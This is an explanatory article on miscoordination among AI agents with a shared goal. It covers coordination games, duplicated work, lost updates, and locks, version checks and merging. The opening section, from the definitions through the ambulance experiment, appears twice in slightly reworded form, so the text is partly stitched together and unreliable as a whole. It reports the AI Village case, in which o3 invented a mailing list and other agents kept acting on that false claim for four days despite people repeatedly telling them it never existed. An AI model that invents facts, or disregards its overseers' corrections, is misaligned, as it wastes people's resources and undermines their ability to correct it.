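# Miscoordination among AI agents that share a goal

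## What is miscoordination, and how does it differ from conflict or one agent's mistake?

Miscoordination occurs when agents that have the same goal achieve less than they jointly could have because their actions do not fit together. For example, two flatmates might each buy milk on the way home, or each leave it to the other and have none. The same thing happens among AI agents, which companies now run in groups.

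An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) inside software that lets it work in a loop. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), the model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a code editor or a web browser, observes the outcome, and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Words like "plan", "goal" and "want" are shorthand for patterns in the system's behaviour, and Reid and colleagues stress that they don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

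A team of LLM agents is several of these loops running side by side on one piece of work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams with networks of computers. In both, the members work at the same time, each sees only part of the whole, they learn about one another through messages, and any of them may fail. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what belongs to one agent from what the team shares by who can change it. Only the agent can directly change its own working text and reasoning, but any agent can change the files, mailboxes or databases that the team uses, which make up the team's shared state.

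Yang and colleagues give an example with two coding agents. Agent A reads a file of utility functions and starts to write a program that calls one of them, `f_A`. Meanwhile, agent B tidies the file and renames `f_A` to `func_A`. A then saves a program that calls a function that no longer exists. Each agent did its own task correctly, but the software is broken.

### Identical preferences and a shortfall

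A precise definition comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation among AI systems. It has two parts. The agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, which makes the situation a common-interest setting. And they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best outcome open to them together. If *U(x)* is the value that every agent attaches to outcome *x*, and *x′* is what actually happened, the shortfall is

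max *U(x)* − *U(x′)*.

The second part depends on the first because "the best outcome" has one meaning when everyone ranks the outcomes the same way. If their rankings differ, the phrase may have no meaning, and a loss for the group becomes much harder to define.

Agents share a goal when they rank the possible outcomes the same way. Suppose two agents both want a prize that only one can win. Agent 1 ranks "agent 1 wins" first and agent 2 ranks "agent 2 wins" first, so they disagree about who should win. Hammond and colleagues call such preferences symmetric, and they do not count as a shared goal. If the two are on one team and the prize goes to the team or to nobody, their preferences are identical. A practical check is to describe the outcome each agent wants without using the word "I". Two coding agents that are each told "get your change accepted" have the same instruction, but they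 are rivals if the project can accept only one change. Two agents told "make the release work" share a goal.

People seldom share exactly the same goal. Two footballers on the same team both want to win, but each may also care who scores. AI agents can share a goal exactly more easily, because one person or company can give several of them the same objective. Hammond and colleagues also include cases where the goals match only approximately. Two self-driving cars with different owners have slightly different goals, since each owner would like to arrive first, but a collision would harm either owner far more than overtaking could help. Hammond and colleagues don't specify how closely the goals must match.

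Researchers can read the best joint outcome of a toy game from its payoff table, but in real work they have to estimate it, usually with a proxy. For example, *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a model that each hold part of a problem with a single copy that holds all of it.

### Two drivers

In the smallest example, two drivers approach each other on a road with no traffic law. Each must keep to her own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they block each other and each gets 0. Because the drivers' payoffs are always equal, the payoff table needs only one number per cell.

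| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

"Both left" is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. If one driver switches to the right while the other stays on the left, her payoff drops from 1 to 0. "Both right" is an equilibrium for the same reason and gives the same payoffs, so the table provides no reason to prefer either convention.

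Now suppose the drivers have never met and cannot signal. If A keeps left with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, the expected payoff is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With two fair coins this comes to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half of what the drivers could have got. Neither driver can improve this alone. If B tosses a fair coin, A's expected payoff is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is 0.5 for any *p*, however careful or skilled A is. The odds are worse with more drivers; if five must all match, coin tosses succeed one time in sixteen on average.

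A developer therefore cannot perfect an agent for such a situation in isolation. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium. Keeping left on the road, by contrast, is safe only if oncoming drivers also keep left.

The figure of 0.5 assumes random choice. Real agents often do better because some options, which economists call focal points, stand out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) describe two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Random picks would match once in a hundred tries on average, but people tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. Across more than 20 models, Aharon and colleagues found that LLMs often coordinated this way as well as humans or better.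 The models failed when the obvious answer depended on numerical common sense or on subtle cultural knowledge.

Agents that are copies of one model also have an advantage, because whatever stands out to one probably stands out to the other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this with one-shot games without communication, in which each model knew that its partner was the same model. Scores ran from −1 (the worst joint outcome) through 0 (the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy) to 1 (the joint optimum). In the driving game, coin tossing would score 0 and reliable matching 1. The two leading commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller models scored above 0 when the copies had to match but below −0.5 when they had to choose differently. Copies that reason identically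 tend to make the same choice, which helps two drivers pick the same side of the road but hurts two workers who should take different jobs.

### The ambulance experiment

In the driving game, the agents have no convention. Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when each agent has a good convention but the two are incompatible. They fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one on US driving rules, under which a driver moves right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which they took to require a move to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples and people reviewed them.

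In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model turned the scene into a text description, and each of the two driving models then chose a single manoeuvre, such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The models could not negotiate first. A run counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The pair with different national rules failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%). GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

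A gap of that size is not due to chance, even with 40 runs. It shows that agents with a shared goal can obstruct each other because each follows its own rules, and that training each agent to be more correct by local standards can make the pair perform worse. It is very little evidence of how often this would happen on a road, because the experimenters chose the two conventions for their clash and note that the set-up leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. The experiment also compares the mixed pair only with untuned models, so it can't separate the effect of clashing conventions from any damage done by the tuning itself. Testing a pair of models both tuned on US rules would have separated the two. I would treat the 77.5% as proof that the mechanism exists, but not as an estimate of how often it occurs.

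## What is miscoordination, and how does it differ from conflict or one agent's mistake?

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal achieve less than they jointly could have because their actions do not fit together. For example, two flatmates each buy milk on the way home, or each leave it to the other and have none. The same thing happens among AI agents, which companies now run in groups.

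An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) inside software that lets it work in a loop. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), the model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a code editor or a web browser, observes the outcome, and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Words like "plan", "goal" and "want" are shorthand for patterns in what such a system does, and Reid and colleagues stress that the words don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

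A team of LLM agents is several of these loops running side by side on one piece of work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams with networks of computers. In both, the members work at the same time, each sees only part of the whole, they learn about one another through messages, and any of them may fail. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's own state from the team's shared state according to who can change it. Only the agent itself can directly change its working text and reasoning, while any agent can change the files, mailboxes or databases that the team uses.

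Yang and colleagues give an example with two coding agents. Agent A reads a file of utility functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them, `f_A`. While A is still writing, agent B tidies up the utility file and renames the function `func_A`. A then saves its program, which still calls `f_A`. Each agent did its own task correctly, but the software does not run.

### Identical preferences and a shortfall

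A precise definition comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation among AI systems. The agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, which makes the situation a common-interest setting. And they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best outcome open to them together. If *U(x)* is the value that every agent attaches to outcome *x*, and *x′* is what actually happened, the shortfall is

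max *U(x)* − *U(x′)*.

The shortfall makes sense only because the agents rank the outcomes the same way and so agree on which is best. If they ranked them differently, there might be no single best outcome, and a loss for the group would be much harder to define.

Agents share a goal when they rank the possible outcomes the same way, which is different from each wanting the same thing for itself. Suppose two agents both want a prize that only one can win. Agent 1 ranks "agent 1 wins" first and agent 2 ranks "agent 2 wins" first, so they disagree completely about who should win. Hammond and colleagues call such preferences symmetric, and they are not a shared goal. If the two are on one team and the prize goes to the team or to nobody, their preferences are identical. A practical check is to write down the outcomes each agent wants without words like "I" or "your". Two coding agents that are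 each told "get your change accepted" have the same instruction but are rivals if the project can accept only one change, whereas two agents told "make the release work" share a goal.

People seldom have identical objectives. Two footballers on the same team both want to win, but each may also care who scores. AI agents can share an objective more easily, because one person or company can assign the same one to several of them. Hammond and colleagues also include cases where the objectives match only approximately. Two self-driving cars with different owners have slightly different interests, since each would like to arrive first, but a collision would harm either of them far more than overtaking could help. Hammond and colleagues don't specify how close the match must be.

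You can read the best joint outcome of a toy game from a table, but in real work you have to estimate it, usually with a proxy. For example, *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a model that each hold part of a problem with a single copy that holds all of it.

### Two drivers

In the smallest example, two drivers approach each other on a road with no traffic law. Each must keep to her own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they block each other and each gets 0. A payoff table for this game needs only one number per cell because both drivers always get the same payoff.

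| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

"Both left" is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only her own choice. If one driver switches to the right while the other stays on the left, her payoff drops from 1 to 0. "Both right" is an equilibrium for the same reason and has the same payoffs, so the table gives no reason to prefer either convention.

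Now suppose the drivers have never met and cannot signal. If A keeps left with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, the expected payoff is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With two fair coins, the expected payoff is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half of what the drivers could have had. Neither driver can raise it alone. Once B tosses a fair coin, A's expected payoff is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so A's care and skill make no difference. Matching is harder with more drivers. If five must all match, coin tosses succeed one time in sixteen.

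A developer therefore cannot perfect an agent for such a situation in isolation. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium. On the road, by contrast, keeping left avoids a collision only if the oncoming driver also keeps left.

The figure of 0.5 assumes random choice, but real agents often do better because some options stand out. Game theorists call these options focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) describe two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Random picks would match once in a hundred tries, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Across more than 20 models, Aharon and colleagues found that LLMs often coordinated this way as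 well as humans or better. The models failed when the obvious answer depended on numerical common sense or subtle cultural knowledge.

Agents that are copies of one model have a further advantage, since whatever stands out to one probably stands out to the other. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, using one-shot games without communication. They told each model that its partner was the same model. They scored results from −1 (the worst joint outcome) through 0 (the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy) to 1 (the joint optimum). In the driving game, coin tossing would score 0 and reliable matching 1. The two leading commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller models scored above 0 when the copies had to match but below −0.5 when they had to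 choose differently. Copies that reason identically tend to make the same choice, which hurts when, for example, two workers should take different jobs.

### When each agent brings its own convention

The drivers above have no convention. Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when each agent has a good convention but the two are incompatible. They fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One learned US driving rules, under which a driver moves right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, which in the experiment required moving left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

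In each simulation, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model turned the scene into a text description, and each of the two driving models chose a manoeuvre such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The models had no chance to agree on a side first. A run counted as a failure if their moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The pair with different national rules failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%). GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

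Even with 40 runs, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. So agents with a common aim can obstruct each other because each follows its rules, and training that makes each agent more correct by local standards can make the pair worse. The 77.5% is best taken as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often this would happen on a real road, because the researchers picked two conventions that clash and, as they note, left out complex sensors and continuous control. They also didn't test a pair of models both tuned on US rules, which would have separated the effect of clashing conventions from any side effect of the tuning.

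Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found the same kind of clash in newer models without deliberately introducing it. In their game, Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess. A right guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the score, or subtract 5 to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also back out for a small payoff. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both work perfectly if both players use the same one. If Alice has no idea which meaning Bob will assume, and he guesses anyway, her signal is worth 0 on average, while removing the wall yields a certain 5.

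Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, and then used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated "light on means dog" as the natural convention. Agents built on different models scored well below the safe score of 5. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems improve, but Hayler and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably do better.

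### Conflict, collusion and individual error

Miscoordination in the driving game becomes conflict if the drivers prefer different sides. Suppose "both left" gives A 2 points and B 1, "both right" gives A 1 and B 2, and a mismatch still gives both nothing. Both drivers would rather pass than block each other, but if each insists on their preferred side, they get stuck as before. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as agents with different but overlapping goals reaching an outcome that some of them could improve on without making any other worse off. They also classify the depletion of a common resource as conflict, though this is disputable when all the users work for one owner.

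The two blocked roads look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. In the original game, one driver can announce "left" and the other has good reason to believe her and follow, because neither could gain by lying or deviating. In the altered game, the same announcement may be a bargaining move, and B may prefer to hold out. Better information can be enough to fix miscoordination, while resolving conflict also takes trust, incentives or enforcement.

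Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents coordinate successfully when other people need them to compete. The usual example is pricing programs that together keep prices high at customers' expense.

Miscoordination also differs from one agent's mistake. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, which suggests checking whether the harm remains when the agent runs alone. In the example of the renamed function, A's program would have worked if B had not been there. If A had misremembered the function's name, the program would have failed with or without B, and the mistake would have been A's.

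The test does not sort every case cleanly. In the cat and dog example, the loss occurred only because the two players' assumptions clashed, so it is miscoordination. But Alice also passed up a safer move that did not depend on how Bob read the light, whereas the two drivers with their coins had no safer move. A player can misjudge how much she knows about her partner, which is an individual error even though it shows only when she plays with a partner.

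Four failures among LLM agents deserve separate treatment. Agents duplicate work when two of them do a job that only one needed to do. They can also overwrite each other's changes. In the case Yang and colleagues describe, two agents open the same version of a file and edit different parts, and the later save silently erases the earlier one (a lost update). Agents deadlock when each holds a resource that another needs and none can proceed until another lets go. *DPBench* (2026) reproduces this circular wait with LLM agents that claim shared resources at the same moment. Agents exhaust a resource when each takes an amount that would be harmless alone, but the total is more than the resource can bear.

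All four are hard to score for the same reason. A reviewer who checks each agent against its instructions may find nothing wrong, even though the team did worse than it could have. If the reviewer looks only at the result, they must decide what it should have been and which agent, if any, to blame for the shortfall.

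## Why do agents with the same goal do the same work twice?

Agents duplicate work mainly because they are alike. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, as in the one-shot games above. When they share a task list, they usually choose the most obvious task, which would be sensible for an agent working alone.

Suppose five agents face five equally important tasks, and each task needs only one agent. Each agent picks a task without knowing what the others pick. If the agents are identical and deterministic, they all pick the same task, and the team covers one of the five. If each picks at random, all five agents miss a given task with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 0.328. On average the team then covers

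5 × (1 − (4/5)⁵) ≈ 3.36 tasks.

A perfect split requires five different picks, which happens with probability

5! / 5⁵ = 120 / 3125 = 3.84%.

Tossing dice looks like a crude way to allocate work, but agents that all choose in the same way can't beat it. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if *N* agents draw independently from one shared probability distribution over *K* tasks, the chance that they pick *N* different tasks is at most

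(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

For five agents and five tasks, this is again 3.84%. The bound holds for any model, shared prompt and degree of randomness, so improving the shared prompt can't help the agents exceed it, at least on the first pick. To do that, the agents have to differ in some way, communicate or take turns.

### A label, and a rule for using it

Yuan and colleagues built a game called DivvyBench to study this. Two copies of a model see the same eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and have ten steps to collect them all. At each step, both choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. In one setting, a target counts only if exactly one agent chooses it, so the agents must split up. In another, both must choose the same target for it to count. A third setting mixes the two kinds of target. In every setting, the agents succeed or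 fail as a team.

Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights, with 150 episodes per setting. They compared several ways of instructing the agents to reason. Three of them appear here, each with the share of episodes the team of agents completed.

| Instructions to each agent | Must split up | Must meet | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
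| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

An agent that tries to avoid duplicate work by predicting what its copy will do mostly reruns its own reasoning. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both go for the blue one and collide. The agents' predictions were right more than 90% of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up.

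Theory of Scene is a set of extra instructions that requires no training. Each agent first checks whether the scene and the agents' roles already divide the work. It then works out whether each target requires several agents at once, only one, or a sequence of stages. Based on this, it divides the work for the whole team, using an order that its partner can reconstruct (alphabetical, for instance), and takes the part that matches its own role. The roles are just labels, "Leader" and "Follower".

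Both the labels and the instructions were necessary. With the instructions but no labels, and with randomness switched off, pairs that had to split up succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Adding randomness helped much less, as unlabelled pairs reached only 11.3% at the highest setting. When Yuan and colleagues told two agents which was Leader and which was Follower, but not how to use those labels to divide the balls, the pair completed no episodes with randomness switched off.

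Other differences between agents help only when the agents need to act differently. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, pairs told only to take the most useful action split up successfully in 94.7% of episodes, because each agent started from the top of its own list. When the agents had to meet instead, their success rate fell from 96.7% to zero for the same reason. Agents that predicted their partner's actions also did better when paired with Gemma-4-26B, a capable model from another family, but not when paired with a smaller Qwen model.

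How often copies choose the same work depends on the model. Two copies of GPT-OSS-20B, given only the simplest instructions, divided the work successfully in 92.7% of episodes. All the models in the study had 35 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. Sinishaw and colleagues found that two of those systems coordinated better than several smaller models. Dividing the work is also easier in DivvyBench than in most real projects, because both agents get a complete list of tasks.

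Theory of Scene also performed best on average in two established games. In Overcooked, where two agents cook in a shared kitchen, agents using it produced 1.67 times as much as agents given the simplest instructions, while agents that predicted their partner produced 1.41 times as much. In GovSim, five agents draw on one renewable resource for up to 12 rounds. The resource lasted 85% of that time on average with Theory of Scene and 32% with prediction.

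### Sixteen agents and one bug

A far larger project ran into the same difficulty in February 2026. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code. The team was self-assigned, meaning the agents chose their own tasks as they went. They had no lead agent and no way to message each other.

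Carlini had agents claim tasks through files so that no two would do the same job. To claim the work on "if" statements, for example, an agent would add a text file named `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder. If a second agent tried to add the same file, the version-control software rejected it and the agent had to choose another task. When the first agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared code and deleted the file.

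This worked well while there were plenty of separate tasks. At first the compiler failed many different tests, so each agent could take one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile.

The agents then moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is in effect one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini reports that having 16 agents didn't help at this stage. He doesn't explain why the claim files didn't prevent this, but even a perfect claim system would not have made the team faster, because 15 agents would have had to wait while one fixed the bug.

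To help the agents find different bugs, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. His new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If not, the agent could compile more files with GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. Because the selection was random, different agents ran into different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those took a further round of tests on pairs.

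Randomness helped Carlini's agents more than it helped the unlabelled pairs in DivvyBench because it changed what each agent saw. An agent that found a bug in its own share of the files could work on a problem that most of the others had not seen.

Duplication also built up in the code. Agents began each session with no memory of previous ones, and they often wrote functions that the project already had. Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge these duplicates. He also had the agents keep detailed progress notes, so that an agent starting a new session could find out what had been done in earlier ones.

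### Vague assignments

Dividing the work in advance doesn't prevent duplication if the division is unclear. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that breaks a question into parts and hands them to subagents that search at the same time. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Some subagents ran exactly the same searches.

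Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt so that every subagent received an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. It also added rules for how many agents to use, because early versions had sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple query. A simple factual question now gets one agent, a comparison gets two to four, and only complex research gets more than ten. Anthropic doesn't report how much duplication remained, so its account is better evidence of what caused the duplication than of how much the changes reduced it.

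Duplicated work matters because multi-agent systems are expensive to run. Anthropic's use about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The company attributes such gains mainly to the extra tokens the agents can use on a problem, but repeating a search uses tokens and usually finds nothing new.

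### The contact list that never existed

Agents built on different models can also duplicate work if they share a false belief. In the AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, several agents worked towards a common goal, each with its own computer and memory notes, and talked in a group chat. In May and June 2025 their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

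All four agents, including Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus eventually "rebuilt" it from its own mailbox, producing a list of addresses for the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts. The event still took place, with 23 people.

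The agents held on to a related false belief, that their sign-up form had received responses which were then lost. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day record, includes a message in which an organiser told them this was wrong and explained that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory."

The invention was o3's mistake, and o3 could have made it alone, but the other agents multiplied the wasted work. AI Digest observes that they tended to accept o3's claims at face value, write them into their notes, and then treat them as something to act on. It may be reasonable for four agents to search for a missing file if they divide up the places to look and stop when someone establishes that it isn't there. These agents did neither effectively. Better labels or task claims would not have helped much, because the task had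 no point.

### When a second worker is worth having

Some repeated work is useful. Carlini's use of GCC was a kind of repetition, since both compilers processed the same source code, but it provided a reliable comparison. Teams also repeat work deliberately to catch errors or to avoid waiting for a slow worker.

A second check is more useful when the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they are copies that always reason identically, both miss it 20% of the time, and the second review adds nothing. Similarity between agents leads them to duplicate work, and it also makes the duplicate less useful as a check.

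A backup agent helps when delays are unpredictable. Suppose a job takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 100 minutes otherwise, so it averages 19 minutes. If two agents start it together and their delays are independent, the team waits 100 minutes only one time in a hundred, and the average wait drops to 10.9 minutes. If the slower agent stops as soon as the faster one finishes, the total work rises only from 19 to 21.8 agent-minutes. But if the job is slow because it is hard, both agents will be slow and the backup is wasted.

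Counting overlaps can't separate these cases, although it can help show where to look. Silva and Macharet (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?*, had small teams of LLM agents deliver water, food and medicine to victims in a simulated building. The researchers counted how often agents returned to rooms they had already visited and how often two or more agents were in the same room. In one test, two agents running Qwen2.5-32B helped every victim but shared a room seven times, compared with once for a simple rule-based program on the same map. Under the program's rules, each agent skipped a victim if a closer agent could provide everything the victim needed. Logs showed that one LLM agent often followed the other, which made the mission longer.

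That comparison comes from only one run, and two agents visiting the same room is not always a failure. If a victim needs both water and medicine and each agent carries only one of them, both agents have to go there. The rule-based program is a useful comparison because it gives some idea of how much overlap the job requires.

To tell waste from useful redundancy, an evaluator could use a log of who worked on what to find jobs that two agents both did, then check whether the team used the duplicate result. The duplicate was probably waste if nobody compared it with the other result, combined the two, or used it because it arrived earlier. If the team did use it, the evaluator can run the same tasks many times with and without the second agent and compare accuracy, time and cost. When the second agent serves as a check on the first, tasks with known answers would show how often both make the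 same mistake.

Anyone evaluating duplicated work should also consider what else the second agent could have done. When Carlini's agents were all stuck on one kernel bug, stopping 15 of them would have saved money but would not have finished the compiler any sooner. Once the agents could find different bugs, each duplicated fix took time that an agent could have spent on another bug.

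## How do agents come to overwrite each other's changes?

An agent overwrites a teammate's change when it saves a whole file that it edited from an older copy. Suppose `utils.py` contains two functions, `parse` and `format`. Agent A has to speed up `parse`, and agent B has to fix a bug in `format`.

1. A reads version 1 of the file.
2. B reads version 1 too.
3. A speeds up `parse` in its copy and saves the whole file as version 2.
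4. B fixes `format` in its copy, which still has the slow `parse`, and saves the whole file as version 3.

Version 3 contains B's fix but not A's improvement. Both edits were correct. Neither agent gets an error message, and A may already have reported its task as done. If B had read the file after step 3, both edits would have survived.

Ordinary programs can lose updates in the same way, but Yang and colleagues point out that LLM agents leave much more time for it to happen. An agent may reason for minutes between reading a file and saving it, while a simple tool action takes milliseconds. Suppose three teammates each save the same file once an hour on average, at random times. If an agent saves the file five minutes after reading it, there is about a 22% chance (1 − e^(−0.25)) that a teammate has saved it in between. For a program that takes 50 milliseconds, the chance is about 0.004%.

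In a small test built to cause collisions, *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to one shared record at the same time, with the last write replacing any earlier ones. The agents silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the instructions for running several copies of its coding agent at once, warns that two agents editing the same file will cause overwrites. The product uses locks to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but the instructions advise users to avoid file conflicts by giving each agent its own set of files.

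### Locks, version checks and merging

A lock allows only one agent at a time to use the file. A takes the lock before step 1, and B has to wait until A has saved version 2 and released the lock. B then reads a copy that already has the faster `parse`, so both edits survive. The agents must take the lock before they read the file. If they lock it only while saving, B can still save its old copy over A's work once A has finished.

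When one agent locks a whole file, another agent that needs the file has to wait while the first one thinks. Locking single functions instead would let both agents work at once, but the system would have to track many more locks. Agents that need several locks can also deadlock. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that locks slowed its agents down.

With a version check, neither agent has to wait. Both read version 1 and work at the same time, but the system accepts a save only if the file is still at the version the agent read. It accepts A's save, which moves the file to version 2, and then rejects B's. B has to read the file again and redo its fix. Neither agent overwrites the other's change, but B may lose minutes of work, and this may happen repeatedly on a file that is edited often.

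A check on the saved file also misses changes to files that the agent only read. In the earlier example of the renamed function, agent A read the utility file but saved a different one, which nobody else had touched. To catch this conflict, the system would have to track everything each agent reads. Agents read widely, so many of the changes it flagged would not affect their work. Reads are also hard to track. *S-Bus* reconstructs them from agents' web traffic, but Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoAgent* that *S-Bus* missed 74% of the reads in one of its coding workloads.

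The third technique gives each agent its own copy and merges the copies later. Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, compares each copy with version 1, their last common version. Only A changed `parse` and only B changed `format`, so Git combines the two edits. If both agents had changed the same lines, Git would report a merge conflict, and an agent or a person would have to resolve it.

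Whoever resolves a merge conflict can still discard one of the changes. In the compiler project, Carlini gave each agent its own copy. The agents could handle the frequent merge conflicts, but they still overwrote each other's fixes for the same Linux bug. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 1,469 conflicting passages in public projects to which agents had contributed. In 49.6% of them, the project ended up with exactly the later contributor's version, though it may have had good reasons to drop the earlier one. Keeping both versions would have produced the final code in only 12.8%.

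Git also can't detect whether changes that merge cleanly will work together. Some shared state is impractical to copy, such as a live database or a cluster of servers that customers are using.

Some records can be kept without overwriting anything. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) replaced a shared task file with a log that agents can only add to. Every agent ended up with the same complete log, whereas a tracker that used an ordinary file lost simultaneous changes. A log works well for a list of events, such as "agent A claimed task 4", but it helps less with code, because a program needs one current version of each function.

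### What protection costs

Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on a live cluster. A faulty update had left several services running the wrong software. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of these services, using whatever software that service was running.

Agent A listed the services before agent B's trial copy existed, and B read the service's settings before A repaired them. A then fixed everything on its list, and B made the trial copy from the settings it had read. Both reported success, but the trial copy had the faulty software and was due to receive customers' traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the trial copy would have had the right software. Giving each agent its own things to change would not have helped, since they never changed the same thing.

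| Method | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty trial copy |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct, after a deadlock forced B to restart |
| Version check | 63.7 s | Correct, after B redid all its work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct, after B repaired one setting |

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, notifies an agent when a teammate changes something the agent has read. The agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. The system also stores a way to undo each reversible action, in case two actions happen in the wrong order. It has to delay irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the agents earlier in its planned order have finished.

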